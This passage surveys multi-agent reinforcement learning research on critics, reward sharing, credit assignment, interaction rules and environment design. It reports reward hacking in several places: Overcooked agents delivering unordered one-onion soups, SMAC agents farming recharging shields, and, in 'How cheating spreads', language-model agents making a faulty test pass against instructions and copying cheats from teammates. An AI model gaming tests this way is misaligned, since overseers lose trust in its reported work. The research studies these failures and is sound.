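MAPPO has a milder version of this problem. Its critic estimates the results of the agents' actual policies, so its estimates reflect their mistakes on average. But the true state doesn't include what each agent has heard, which affects what the agents will do next.

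Phan and colleagues replaced the true state with a summary of all the agents' memories. On Dec-Tiger and MessySMAC, their method did better than methods that use the true state. MessySMAC is a version of SMAC with adjustable observation noise and more varied starts. On the original SMAC maps, where observations have no noise, their method was competitive but not better.

Lee and colleagues used TABX to study when the full state helps a critic. They designed some scenarios in which each unit can see most of what matters and others in which it can't. In crossfire and vsrangers, units can infer most of the enemy's situation from their own observations. In clover, units start back to back, with enemies out of sight or hidden in bushes. Ribbon is similar, but enemies can also approach at an angle from outside a unit's view.

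Lee and colleagues trained teams with IPPO, whose critic sees only what the unit sees, and MAPPO, whose critic sees everything. To measure the critics' errors, they took 128 states from recorded battles, returned the simulator to each one, and played on from there 128 times with the current policy. They treated the average reward the team earned from each state as the true value and compared it with the critic's estimate.

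The critic that saw the full state was substantially more accurate in the scenarios designed to require that information, and had little or no advantage in the others. IPPO teams won more often than MAPPO teams in crossfire, vsrangers and ambush. Lee and colleagues suggest that irrelevant information about the rest of the battlefield can mislead a critic.

They also found that, across eight scenarios, IPPO tended to earn less reward relative to MAPPO the less accurate its critic was than MAPPO's. The difference between the two methods in value error had a correlation of −0.82 with their difference in total reward.

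Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that better estimates improve performance. But a correlation across eight scenarios can't establish that, especially when the scenarios also differ in their units and terrain. Better performance could also improve the estimates, because the results of a team that wins reliably are easier to predict.

A longer experiment on ribbon provides stronger evidence that the critic's information matters. After a billion training steps, units trained with MAPPO won nearly every battle, while those trained with IPPO still struggled. The units had the same limited view under both algorithms, but only MAPPO's critic received information about enemies outside that view.

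## How does the way rewards are shared change what agents learn?

Changing the rewards can turn one game into another while the rules and the screen stay the same. An early example used Atari's Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth and each tries to get it past the other. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* changed only the points each agent received when the ball went out of play.

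In ordinary Pong, a player who scores gets +1 and the opponent gets −1. In the cooperative version, both get −1 no matter who misses. The researchers also tried versions in between, by keeping the penalty for a miss at −1 and varying the scorer's reward, ρ:

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

A separate DQN controlled each paddle, and both saw the whole screen. After training, the agents played ten games under each scheme, with these average results:

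| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (cooperative) | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The cooperative agents learned to send the ball straight across. In some rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball back and forth almost indefinitely. Only some rallies reached this pattern, so rally length varied enormously.

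As the rewards shifted from competitive to cooperative, rallies got shorter before they got longer. They were shortest at ρ = 0, where an agent neither gains nor loses when the other misses.

The agents also stopped serving once ρ fell to zero or below, because they could then only lose points by playing. The researchers wanted them to keep the ball in play, but an agent can also avoid penalties by never serving. In the tests, the agents chose one of four actions at random 1% of the time, so they would serve by accident about once in 400 frames, close to the observed rate.

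Sharing the ordinary points would not have produced cooperation. If each player gave half its points to the other, the +1 and −1 would cancel out, and neither agent would have anything to learn from. Sharing can help only if the players' choices affect their combined reward.

### Sharing payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

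Now let each agent receive (1 − w) of its own payoff plus w of the other's. Its reward becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5w |
| Defect | 5(1 − w) | 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 5(1 − w), which means w > 0.4. If the other defects, cooperating is better when 5w > 1, which means w > 0.2. There are therefore three cases:

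- Below w = 0.2, defecting is always better.
- Between 0.2 and 0.4, the best choice is the opposite of the other agent's. At w = 0.3, for example, defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5 instead of 3, but cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 1.
- Above 0.4, cooperating is always better.

In the middle range, the two agents can settle into a stable pattern where one cooperates and the other defects. Their combined payoff is then 5, compared with 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect.

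At w = 0.5 the agents have identical rewards, as in a Dec-POMDP, but they don't need to share that much to cooperate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while still resolving the dilemma. The level is 0.6 in this game, and doubling every payoff or adding the same amount to each doesn't change it.

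Longer games have no simple payoff table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents. They started with selfish agents and gradually increased the share of its own reward that each agent split equally among the others.

One test used Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven agents pick apples. Apples stop growing back in a patch if the agents pick all of them. The group earned an average of 295 points when agents kept 33% of their own rewards, and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent still weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's.

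In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the threshold was between 25% and 29%. In one recorded run, an agent became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and earning all its reward from the others' shares.

Sharing rewards did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent does better there in the long run by eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone, so the game was not a true dilemma. Selfish agents learned this only when they first practised in smaller groups.

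The thresholds also depend on how the agents are trained. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, the agents learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own rewards.

### Rewards for groups within groups

A single reward-sharing fraction for all agents cannot describe a contest between teams. *Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of 35 multi-agent games built on Unity, with a tool for defining more complicated relationships between agents. The experimenter arranges the agents in a "social tree", in which agents form teams and teams can form larger groups, and chooses a reward scheme for each branching point.

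The five schemes differ in how one agent's policy can affect the rewards:

| Scheme | Definition |
|---|---|
| Non-learnable | No agent can change its own reward by changing its policy |
| Isolated | An agent's reward doesn't depend on any other agent's policy |
| Competitive | No agent can change the total reward of the group |
| Collaborative | No agent's gain is another's loss, and at least two agents gain together |
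| Mixed | Anything else |

Pong is competitive at ρ = 1, collaborative at ρ = −1, and mixed in between.

One of Arena's examples has four robot ants in two teams. Each ant gets an isolated reward for learning to walk. The two ants in a team share a collaborative reward for pushing a box forward, and a competitive reward depends on which team gets its box to a target first. An ant's final reward is a weighted sum of the three.

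Song and colleagues tested different reward schemes in Crossroads, where agents have to reach the opposite side of a junction, while keeping the movement and the goal the same. When each agent was rewarded only for its own speed, the agents rushed forward and caused a traffic jam. When everyone's reward depended on when the last agent arrived, they learned to wait for one another. When two teams competed to get all their members across first, each team used one agent to block the other team's path. Song and colleagues describe these strategies but don't measure how often they occurred.

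Experimenters can pick ready-made reward functions from a list or write their own. Arena can check whether a custom function fits the chosen scheme by playing an episode, changing one agent's policy, and replaying the episode with the same random seed. This check can reveal a violation but can't prove there are none, however many episodes are sampled.

### Working out who earned the reward

A shared reward encourages agents to help the team but doesn't show which of them helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. If Red and Blue cover both corners, each gets a point, even if Red started on its corner and did nothing.

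When agents share a team reward, the learner can still estimate the effect of Red's actions by averaging over many episodes, but the other agents' behaviour adds noise. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it claims that "a team reward provides no gradient for individual improvement". Suppose each of Red's teammates adds a point to the team's reward in half of all episodes, at random. The variance from these points is 0.25 with one teammate and 2.25 with nine, so with nine the learner needs nine times as many episodes to measure the effect of Red's actions equally well.

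Individual rewards remove much of this noise, but they give an agent no reason to do work that earns a reward only for another agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, demonstrated this in an Overcooked kitchen divided by a counter. One agent, the supplier, has the ingredients and dishes and must pass them across the counter to the other, the cook, who has the pots.

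The team earns 20 points for delivering a soup with three onions. With this reward alone, the agents never learned to deliver one. Researchers therefore usually add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. In this kitchen, the standard bonuses are 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for fetching a dish when one is needed, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

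Urgun and Gungor compared two ways of assigning these bonuses. When the agents split them equally, the team earned an average of 65.6 points from deliveries, or just over three soups per episode. When each bonus went only to the agent that performed the step, the average was only 0.4 points.

They then repeated the comparison with an improved reward. A typical ingredient placement earned 6 points, which were either split between the cook (4.5) and the supplier (1.5) or given entirely to the cook. When the cook got all 6, useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the team again earned almost nothing from deliveries. The total reward was the same in both versions, so the drop must have come from how it was divided between the agents. The two versions would have been identical for a learner that adds all the rewards together before training.

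In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues got their best results when agents kept somewhat more of their own rewards than they would if all rewards were shared equally. They suggest that this made credit assignment easier and discouraged "lazy" agents, which rely on their teammates to do the work.

Another option is a difference reward, which rewards each agent for its contribution to the team's result. The learner can estimate this contribution by comparing the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If Red and Blue each move onto a corner while a third robot wanders around, Red and Blue each get a point and the third robot gets none. The comparison often requires simulating the alternative, which is much easier if the learner can return the simulator to an earlier state.

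### Losing health before winning

Sometimes agents can earn a reward only by first accepting a loss. In TABX, Lee and colleagues give all members of a team the same reward at each step:

change in (average health of allies − average health of enemies)

Each unit's health is measured as a fraction of its maximum. If one unit in a team of two loses half its health, both units' rewards fall by 0.25. At the end of the battle, the team also gets +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

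The penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat altogether. To discourage this, the simulator compares the two sides' health when time runs out and counts a tie as a loss for the trained team. If that team hides until the end and neither side takes damage, it gets −1.

Lee and colleagues designed two scenarios, pingpong and encirclement, to make this problem especially difficult. In both, a single stationary enemy attacks from a distance. The agents lose health as soon as they come within range and gain nothing until they land a precise hit. Early in training, an agent that turns back loses less than one that keeps going and misses, so the learner is likely to reinforce retreat. Encirclement is somewhat easier because agents can approach from the enemy's blind spots.

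The researchers trained teams with MAPPO and tried two ways of encouraging exploration. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its actions. The second was random network distillation, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. This method trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The predictions are poor for states the agents have rarely encountered, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus.

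In pingpong, teams with the novelty bonus began winning a meaningful share of battles after about 15 million steps and later approached the best strategy. In encirclement, the bonus sped up early progress, but results varied between runs. Teams with a moderate entropy bonus reached a similar win rate there after about 20 million steps, so the more elaborate novelty bonus was useful but not essential.

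A novelty bonus can also distract an agent from its task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes an agent rewarded for seeing new screens in Pokémon Red. The agent stopped exploring and stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing screens that counted as new.

### Soups that nobody ordered

Agents that exploit a flaw in their reward in this way are reward hacking. The easier rewards are to edit, the more opportunities an experimenter has to introduce such flaws.

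In the version of Overcooked that Urgun and Gungor used, the cook can start cooking a soup before it has all its ingredients, and the bonus for picking up a cooked soup doesn't depend on whether anyone ordered it. Urgun and Gungor trained five pairs of agents with the standard bonuses and watched them for 150 episodes. The agents delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid, and 386 of those contained a single onion.

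The cook's own rewards help explain this. A single-onion soup earned it 3 points for the onion and 5 for picking up the soup, or 8 in total. A proper soup earned it 9 for the three onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 as its half of the delivery reward, or 24 in total. The cook therefore got 8 points per onion either way, but got them sooner with a single-onion soup.

The bonus for invalid soups was only part of the problem. When the agents split the same bonuses equally, they delivered just 1.2 invalid soups per episode and also made valid ones, probably because the supplier now earned something whenever an onion went into the pot and so kept providing onions.

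Urgun and Gungor had a language model look for flaws in the reward and repair them. They helped it by loading recorded states and comparing the reward for an action with the reward for standing still. This showed, for example, that picking up an invalid soup earned 5 points more than standing still. Penalising invalid soups stopped the agents from making them, but they didn't make valid ones either. The team started delivering valid soups only after the language model also added shared credit for useful ingredient placements.

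In five new training runs, agents trained with the final reward earned an average of 87.2 points from deliveries, compared with 65.6 for agents trained with the standard bonuses shared equally. Results varied so much between runs that this difference could be due to chance, but agents trained with the final reward clearly did better than those trained with the original, unshared bonuses.

Some rewards are designed to be harder to exploit. In the original SMAC, agents earned points for damaging enemies, some of which had shields that recharge. Dharna and colleagues report that agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could earn points for damaging them again. TABX's formula would remove the incentive to do this, because the team loses reward when an enemy regains health.

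Rewarding only victory doesn't solve the problem either. In early SMAC experiments without intermediate rewards, agents learned to leave the area where the learner controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and won battles for them. The researchers wanted wins and rewarded them, but the simulator allowed agents to win without learning to fight.

A better reward can also make a task look much easier. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a language model write a single reward program for several SMAX battles, then used the program to train new teams in two battles not used to design it. With the same learning algorithm and amount of training, the average win rate rose from 51.0% with the default reward to 89.9%.

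Most of the gain came from a battle between 10 marines and 11, where the win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1%. In the other battle, with random units and starting positions, it rose from 74.6% to 83.6%. Urgun ran the reward search only once and had already looked at one of the two battles in pilot experiments, so the size of the gain may not be typical. Even so, a researcher who used only the default reward could easily have blamed MAPPO for the poor results against 11 marines.

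## How do the rules for contact between agents change their behaviour?

Agents' behaviour depends partly on the interaction structure, which is the set of rules for who meets whom, in what order they act, and what each can do to or tell the others. Two agents with the same senses and reward function may fight under one set of rules and ignore each other under another. An experimenter can change these rules directly, or change the conditions that make contact worthwhile, such as the amount of food the agents compete for.

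### Scarce apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment on food and conflict that used a game called Gathering. Two agents moved around a grid, and each earned a point for every apple it collected. A collected apple grew back after a set number of steps. Each agent could also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earned no points, so the beam was useful only because it left more apples for the attacker.

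Each agent was a separate DQN that learned for 40 million steps. Agents fired at each other more often when the game was set to make apples grow back more slowly or to keep a hit agent out for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents had no reason to fire.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost", but only the victim loses that time. A longer removal gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. Penalising agents for each shot would be a different experiment, and the version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) does this. Its beam takes one point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

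The amount of fighting also depended on the agents. Those that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, so it takes a larger network.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey, and a capture brought a larger reward if both were nearby. The wolves hunted together more often when the experimenters raised the bonus for a joint capture or widened the area that counted as nearby. Cooperation was the harder skill in this game, and larger networks made the wolves more cooperative, the opposite of their effect in the first game.

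Later versions of these games changed how a beam affects the group. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes HarvestPatch, where a group that picks too many apples destroys its own supply, as in Commons Harvest. Removing an agent for 50 steps can then help the group because fewer agents are picking apples. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* reuses Gathering to test policies written by language models, but it fixes both the regrowth time and the removal time at 25 steps, so it can't show whether scarcity affects those policies in the same way.

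### When a kill ends the game

Making a game more competitive doesn't always produce more fighting. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, built a flat world in which agents can hit each other, collect healing items, and lose health if they leave a shrinking safe zone. Two agents played at three levels of competitiveness:

- Low: an agent earns one point for each step it survives, and the episode continues until both are dead.
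- Medium: an agent also loses a point for each step it is dead, and the episode ends when only one agent is left.
- High: an agent also earns 100 points for a kill and loses 100 for dying.

Agents averaged less than one kill per episode at every level, and they killed most often at the low level. At the medium level, agents learned to stop attacking when their opponent came within reach.

The rule for ending the episode probably explains this. At the medium and high levels, an agent that kills its only opponent ends the episode, so it stops earning a point for each step it stays alive. At the high level, it gets 100 points for the kill but still loses those later points. In Gathering, by contrast, an attacker keeps playing and has the apples to itself.

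Fanti changed the rewards and the ending rule together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Training also lasted only 10 million steps per version, and longer training might have produced more fighting over the last of the safe zone.

### Boxes, ramps and locks

Agents can also affect one another indirectly, through objects. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes, two ramps and random walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

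Each hider earned a point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. No reward depended on using the objects, but the two teams developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies:

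| Games played in training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together to build a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
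| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the series to end when hiders locked the ramps. Agents could still ride a box, which the researchers called surfing, because the movement rules let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. Hiders also exploited the rules by leaving the playground behind a screen of boxes. Dharna and colleagues report that the earliest versions had no boundary. The final version takes 10 points from agents that stray too far.

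Baker and colleagues also removed parts of the environment. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and every game had the same seven boxes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents went through four stages. With one agent per team and no walls, only two stages appeared, and hiders used boxes as moving shields instead of building shelters.

The researchers concluded that variety in the environment helps agents discover tools. However, removing the walls takes away both a source of variety and something to build against, so it doesn't show which loss matters. A simpler version of the game, with fixed inner walls and only the doors varied, produced four stages, but its ramps couldn't be locked, so it doesn't settle the question either.

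In the version where hiders couldn't lock the ramp, they adapted by pulling it into their room and then blocking the doors with boxes. In the main game, giving each agent its own lock, instead of one for the team, could greatly increase the training needed.

In another variation, points depended on food instead of hiding. Seekers earned points for eating it, and hiders lost the same number. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

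Progress also depended on the training method, so a missing stage doesn't prove that the rules prevented it. With the same computing budget, agents never got past using ramps if the critic received only the agents' own observations. Training also failed when each update used too few samples.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reproduced at least part of the series with a different training method. It reports the same four stages in the simpler version, which has two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp.

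In *AgentGarten* (2026), a recent extension of this work, agents built on pretrained models played hide-and-seek and wrote down lessons for the next round. They were using ramps and building shelters within a handful of games, much sooner than the earlier agents. The models' training data already covered ramps and shelters, so the agents had to learn how to apply that knowledge in the simulated world. The result therefore doesn't show that competition teaches tool use in a few games.

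### Who moves first

Software normally updates one agent at a time, even when the agents are supposed to move together. A simulator that receives moves for Red and Blue in one step call therefore needs a rule for conflicting moves. On their grid, neither robot moves if both try to enter the same square. Without this rule, code that always moved Red first would give Red the square every time. Blue's observation would also be out of date by the time its move took effect.

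*PettingZoo* addresses this with a model in which agents act one at a time, called the Agent Environment Cycle. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Agent Environment Cycle Games*, set out the theory behind it. A turn works like this:

1. The environment names the agent that acts next.
2. That agent receives an up-to-date observation and the total reward it has earned since it last acted.
3. The agent acts, and the environment updates the state.
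4. The environment may then take a turn of its own, for example to make random events happen.

The formal model replaces a fixed order with a function ν(s, i, a, j) that gives the probability that agent j acts next after agent i takes action a in state s. This can describe the card game Uno, in which a card can reverse the order of play. It also suits chess, where a model with simultaneous moves would need a dummy move from the player who is waiting.

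Terry and colleagues proved that every simultaneous game has an equivalent in this model. For Red and Blue, one simultaneous step becomes three turns. Red commits to a move, Blue commits to one without seeing Red's, and the environment then carries out both.

Terry and colleagues traced two problems in popular environments to treating moves as simultaneous. One was in an open-source version of Cleanup, where agents fire beams to clean a river. A beam stops at the first dirty tile it hits. Suppose one dirty tile lies behind another, and only one of the two agents can reach the far tile. If that agent fires second, its beam passes over the tile its partner has just cleaned, and both tiles end up clean. If it fires first, its beam stops at the near tile and the far one stays dirty. Swapping the agents' labels therefore changes the result, and they say nobody noticed this for years.

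The other problem was in Pursuit, where eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random. The code checked for captures after the pursuers and then the evaders had moved, so an evader's random move could deprive the pursuers of a reward they had apparently earned. Terry and colleagues swapped two lines so that the code worked out rewards before the evaders moved. Average reward rose by 22% over four training runs with one algorithm and by 16% with another.

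They attribute the increase to a less noisy reward, which is easier to learn from. But the new capture rule also changes which positions count as captures, so some of the extra reward may come from an easier game. Testing both sets of agents under the same rule would separate the two explanations.

Taking turns keeps observations current but doesn't make the order fair. If Red always acts first, it still reaches a contested square before Blue, although Blue now sees this before choosing its own move. An experimenter can measure the advantage by swapping the robots' places in the order. Taking turns is also slow with very large groups, and *PettingZoo* warns of problems above about 10,000 agents. The library therefore also offers the simultaneous interface.

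### Choosing who gets a message

When language models act as agents, much of their contact consists of messages and shared files. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three parts of this contact by switching them on and off. Memory keeps a record of what an agent has seen and been told. Routing determines who receives each message. A protocol gives messages a fixed structure, such as separate fields for the sender's position and plan.

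The most demanding task puts four to eight agents on a grid, where they collect resources and deliver them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the area around it and can message one teammate at a time. In one version, each message goes to a random teammate. In another, the agent decides whether it needs to send a message, then chooses the recipient. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | No memory or messages | Memory | Memory, random recipient | Memory, chosen recipient | Memory, chosen recipient, protocol |
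|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 42.6 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.9 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 38.7 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |

Sending messages to random teammates raised two of the models' scores by three or four points and made almost no difference to the others. Letting agents choose the recipient raised every model's score and cut the amount of text they sent by 28% to 36%. Choosing the recipient also mattered more than using a fixed format, since structured messages to random teammates led to lower scores than free-form messages to chosen ones.

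However, in the version where agents choose their recipients, they also choose when to stay silent. An experimenter could test which of these two changes matters more by letting agents decide when to send a message but picking the recipient at random.

The protocol made a much bigger difference when five agents had to find a meeting time without revealing their whole calendars. Qwen-Plus agents succeeded in 13.5% of cases without memory, 40% with it, and 63.5% with memory and a protocol that took them through proposals and votes. GPT-5-nano agents went from 1% to 2% with memory, then to 42% when the protocol was added. Stronger models are available in late 2026, and they may need less help to organise a discussion.

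### How cheating spreads

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents read during the experiment.

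Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

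This comparison can't show by itself that agents copied one another, because some problems may lead agents to cheat more than others. A team with such a problem would have more cheating in its record and more agents ready to cheat, even if no agent opened the record.

In other experiments, Vaid wrote the record, so that chance differences between teams could not affect what an agent saw. When the record contained no cheat, 44% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Luna's increase of 52 percentage points is still large, but well short of the 90-point gap in the live teams.

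Luna's high starting rate of cheating came largely from one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone with that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated.

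Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both works as permission and shows agents a method. Cheating dropped after the audit note even though the code on display was the same, which supports the permission explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the method explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 showed neither effect and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

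### Setting the network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

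The same figures would be hard to interpret in a swarm doing ordinary work. Neighbouring agents might cheat because they share a difficult task, or because whoever assigned the work grouped similar agents together. If agents choose their own contacts, as in one version of *MASBench*, those inclined to cheat might seek each other out. It might also be unclear which agent cheated first. An experimenter who decides which agents are linked and introduces the first cheating agent can rule out most of these explanations.

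Even then, the comparison between 44% and 2% gives weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns neighbours' behaviour at random. Vaid chose the first cheater, but after that the agents' own decisions determined who had a cheating neighbour. Anything else that affected a whole neighbourhood could have influenced both figures. For example, failure can encourage cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record.

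The effect of warnings is easier to interpret because Vaid decided which networks would have them. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Timing mattered in smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record.

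Vaid also varied how the agents were linked. In clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, while in random networks they seldom were. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. Random links may carry a cheat to new parts of the network sooner, but with only 12 networks in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

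## Does training on many configurations prepare agents for new ones?

An agent trained in a single configuration often fails when that configuration changes slightly. If the environment has adjustable settings, an experimenter can instead train the agent on many configurations, hoping it will also handle ones it hasn't seen.

How well this works depends partly on what is new. With Red and Blue, an experimenter could change:

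- the layout, by adding walls or marking different squares
- the robots' abilities, by letting Red move two squares at a time
- the partner, by pairing Red with a robot that trained separately
- the rules, by giving points for keeping the marked squares empty

An agent's success with one kind of change is weak evidence that it will handle others. For example, a robot that can navigate any layout of walls may still get in the way of an unfamiliar partner.

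### Three ways to choose what agents practise on

A curriculum moves from easy configurations to harder ones. For example, Red and Blue might start beside the marked squares, then further away as they improve. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used a curriculum to train a simulated hopping robot while another program pushed on its joints. The pushes were limited to a tenth of the robot's strength at first, and the limit rose to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. To write a schedule like this, a designer has to know what makes the task harder and guess how quickly the agent will improve.

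Domain randomisation draws configurations at random, regardless of how well the agent is doing. It has worked well in robotics and in controlling the plasma in tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). But random draws rarely produce structure. For example, blocks scattered over a grid almost never form a maze, so an agent trained this way gets little practice at long detours.

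In unsupervised environment design, the designer leaves some settings open, such as the positions of walls, and a program chooses their values to suit the agent's current policy. Researchers in this field call each completed configuration a level. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the program is equally likely to choose any level, whatever the agent's policy.

The program needs a rule for choosing levels. One option is to look for the agent's lowest score. Another is to look for its highest regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the agent's own return:

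regret(π, θ) = U*(θ) − U(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, U is the return and U* is the best return any policy could achieve. The two rules give different answers for these three levels:

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that minimises the agent's score chooses level C, where nobody can earn anything. On Red and Blue's grid, C might have a wall all the way around one of the marked squares, so practising there would teach the robots nothing. A program that maximises regret chooses B, where the agent has the most room to improve.

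The hopping robot showed the same difference. Once the pushes could match the robot's strength, a program that minimised the robot's reward made the task impossible, and the reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. A program that maximised estimated regret kept the task solvable.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that a policy whose worst regret is as small as possible will succeed on every level where success is possible, provided that at least one policy succeeds on all of them and every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. However, training may not find a policy that minimizes its worst regret.

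### Estimating regret

For many complex tasks, nobody can calculate the best achievable return, as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent to estimate it:

1. A level designer, which is itself a learning program, builds a level.
2. The main agent and the second agent each play the level several times.
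3. The learner estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the main agent's average score.
4. The designer and the second agent receive this number as their reward, and the main agent receives its negative.

Both agents score zero on an impossible level, so the designer gains nothing by building one. If faster solutions earn more reward, the designer does best with the easiest level that the main agent fails, because the second agent scores highest there. As the main agent improves, the designer has to find harder levels, which creates a curriculum without a preset schedule.

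The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the second agent performs. If the main agent scores 0.2 on level B and the second agent scores 0.7, the estimate is 0.5, close to the true regret of 0.6. If the second agent also scores 0.2, the estimate is zero, the same as for an impossible level.

On two mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained on levels that minimised their score reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomisation never reached it in either maze. Each maze had a new layout but kept the same rules and a single agent.

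Other methods do not use a second agent. Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and replays them for training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that PLR can replay only levels that random sampling has already produced. ACCEL avoids this limit by making small edits to high-regret levels, such as changing individual blocks in a maze, as *TRACED* (2025) describes.

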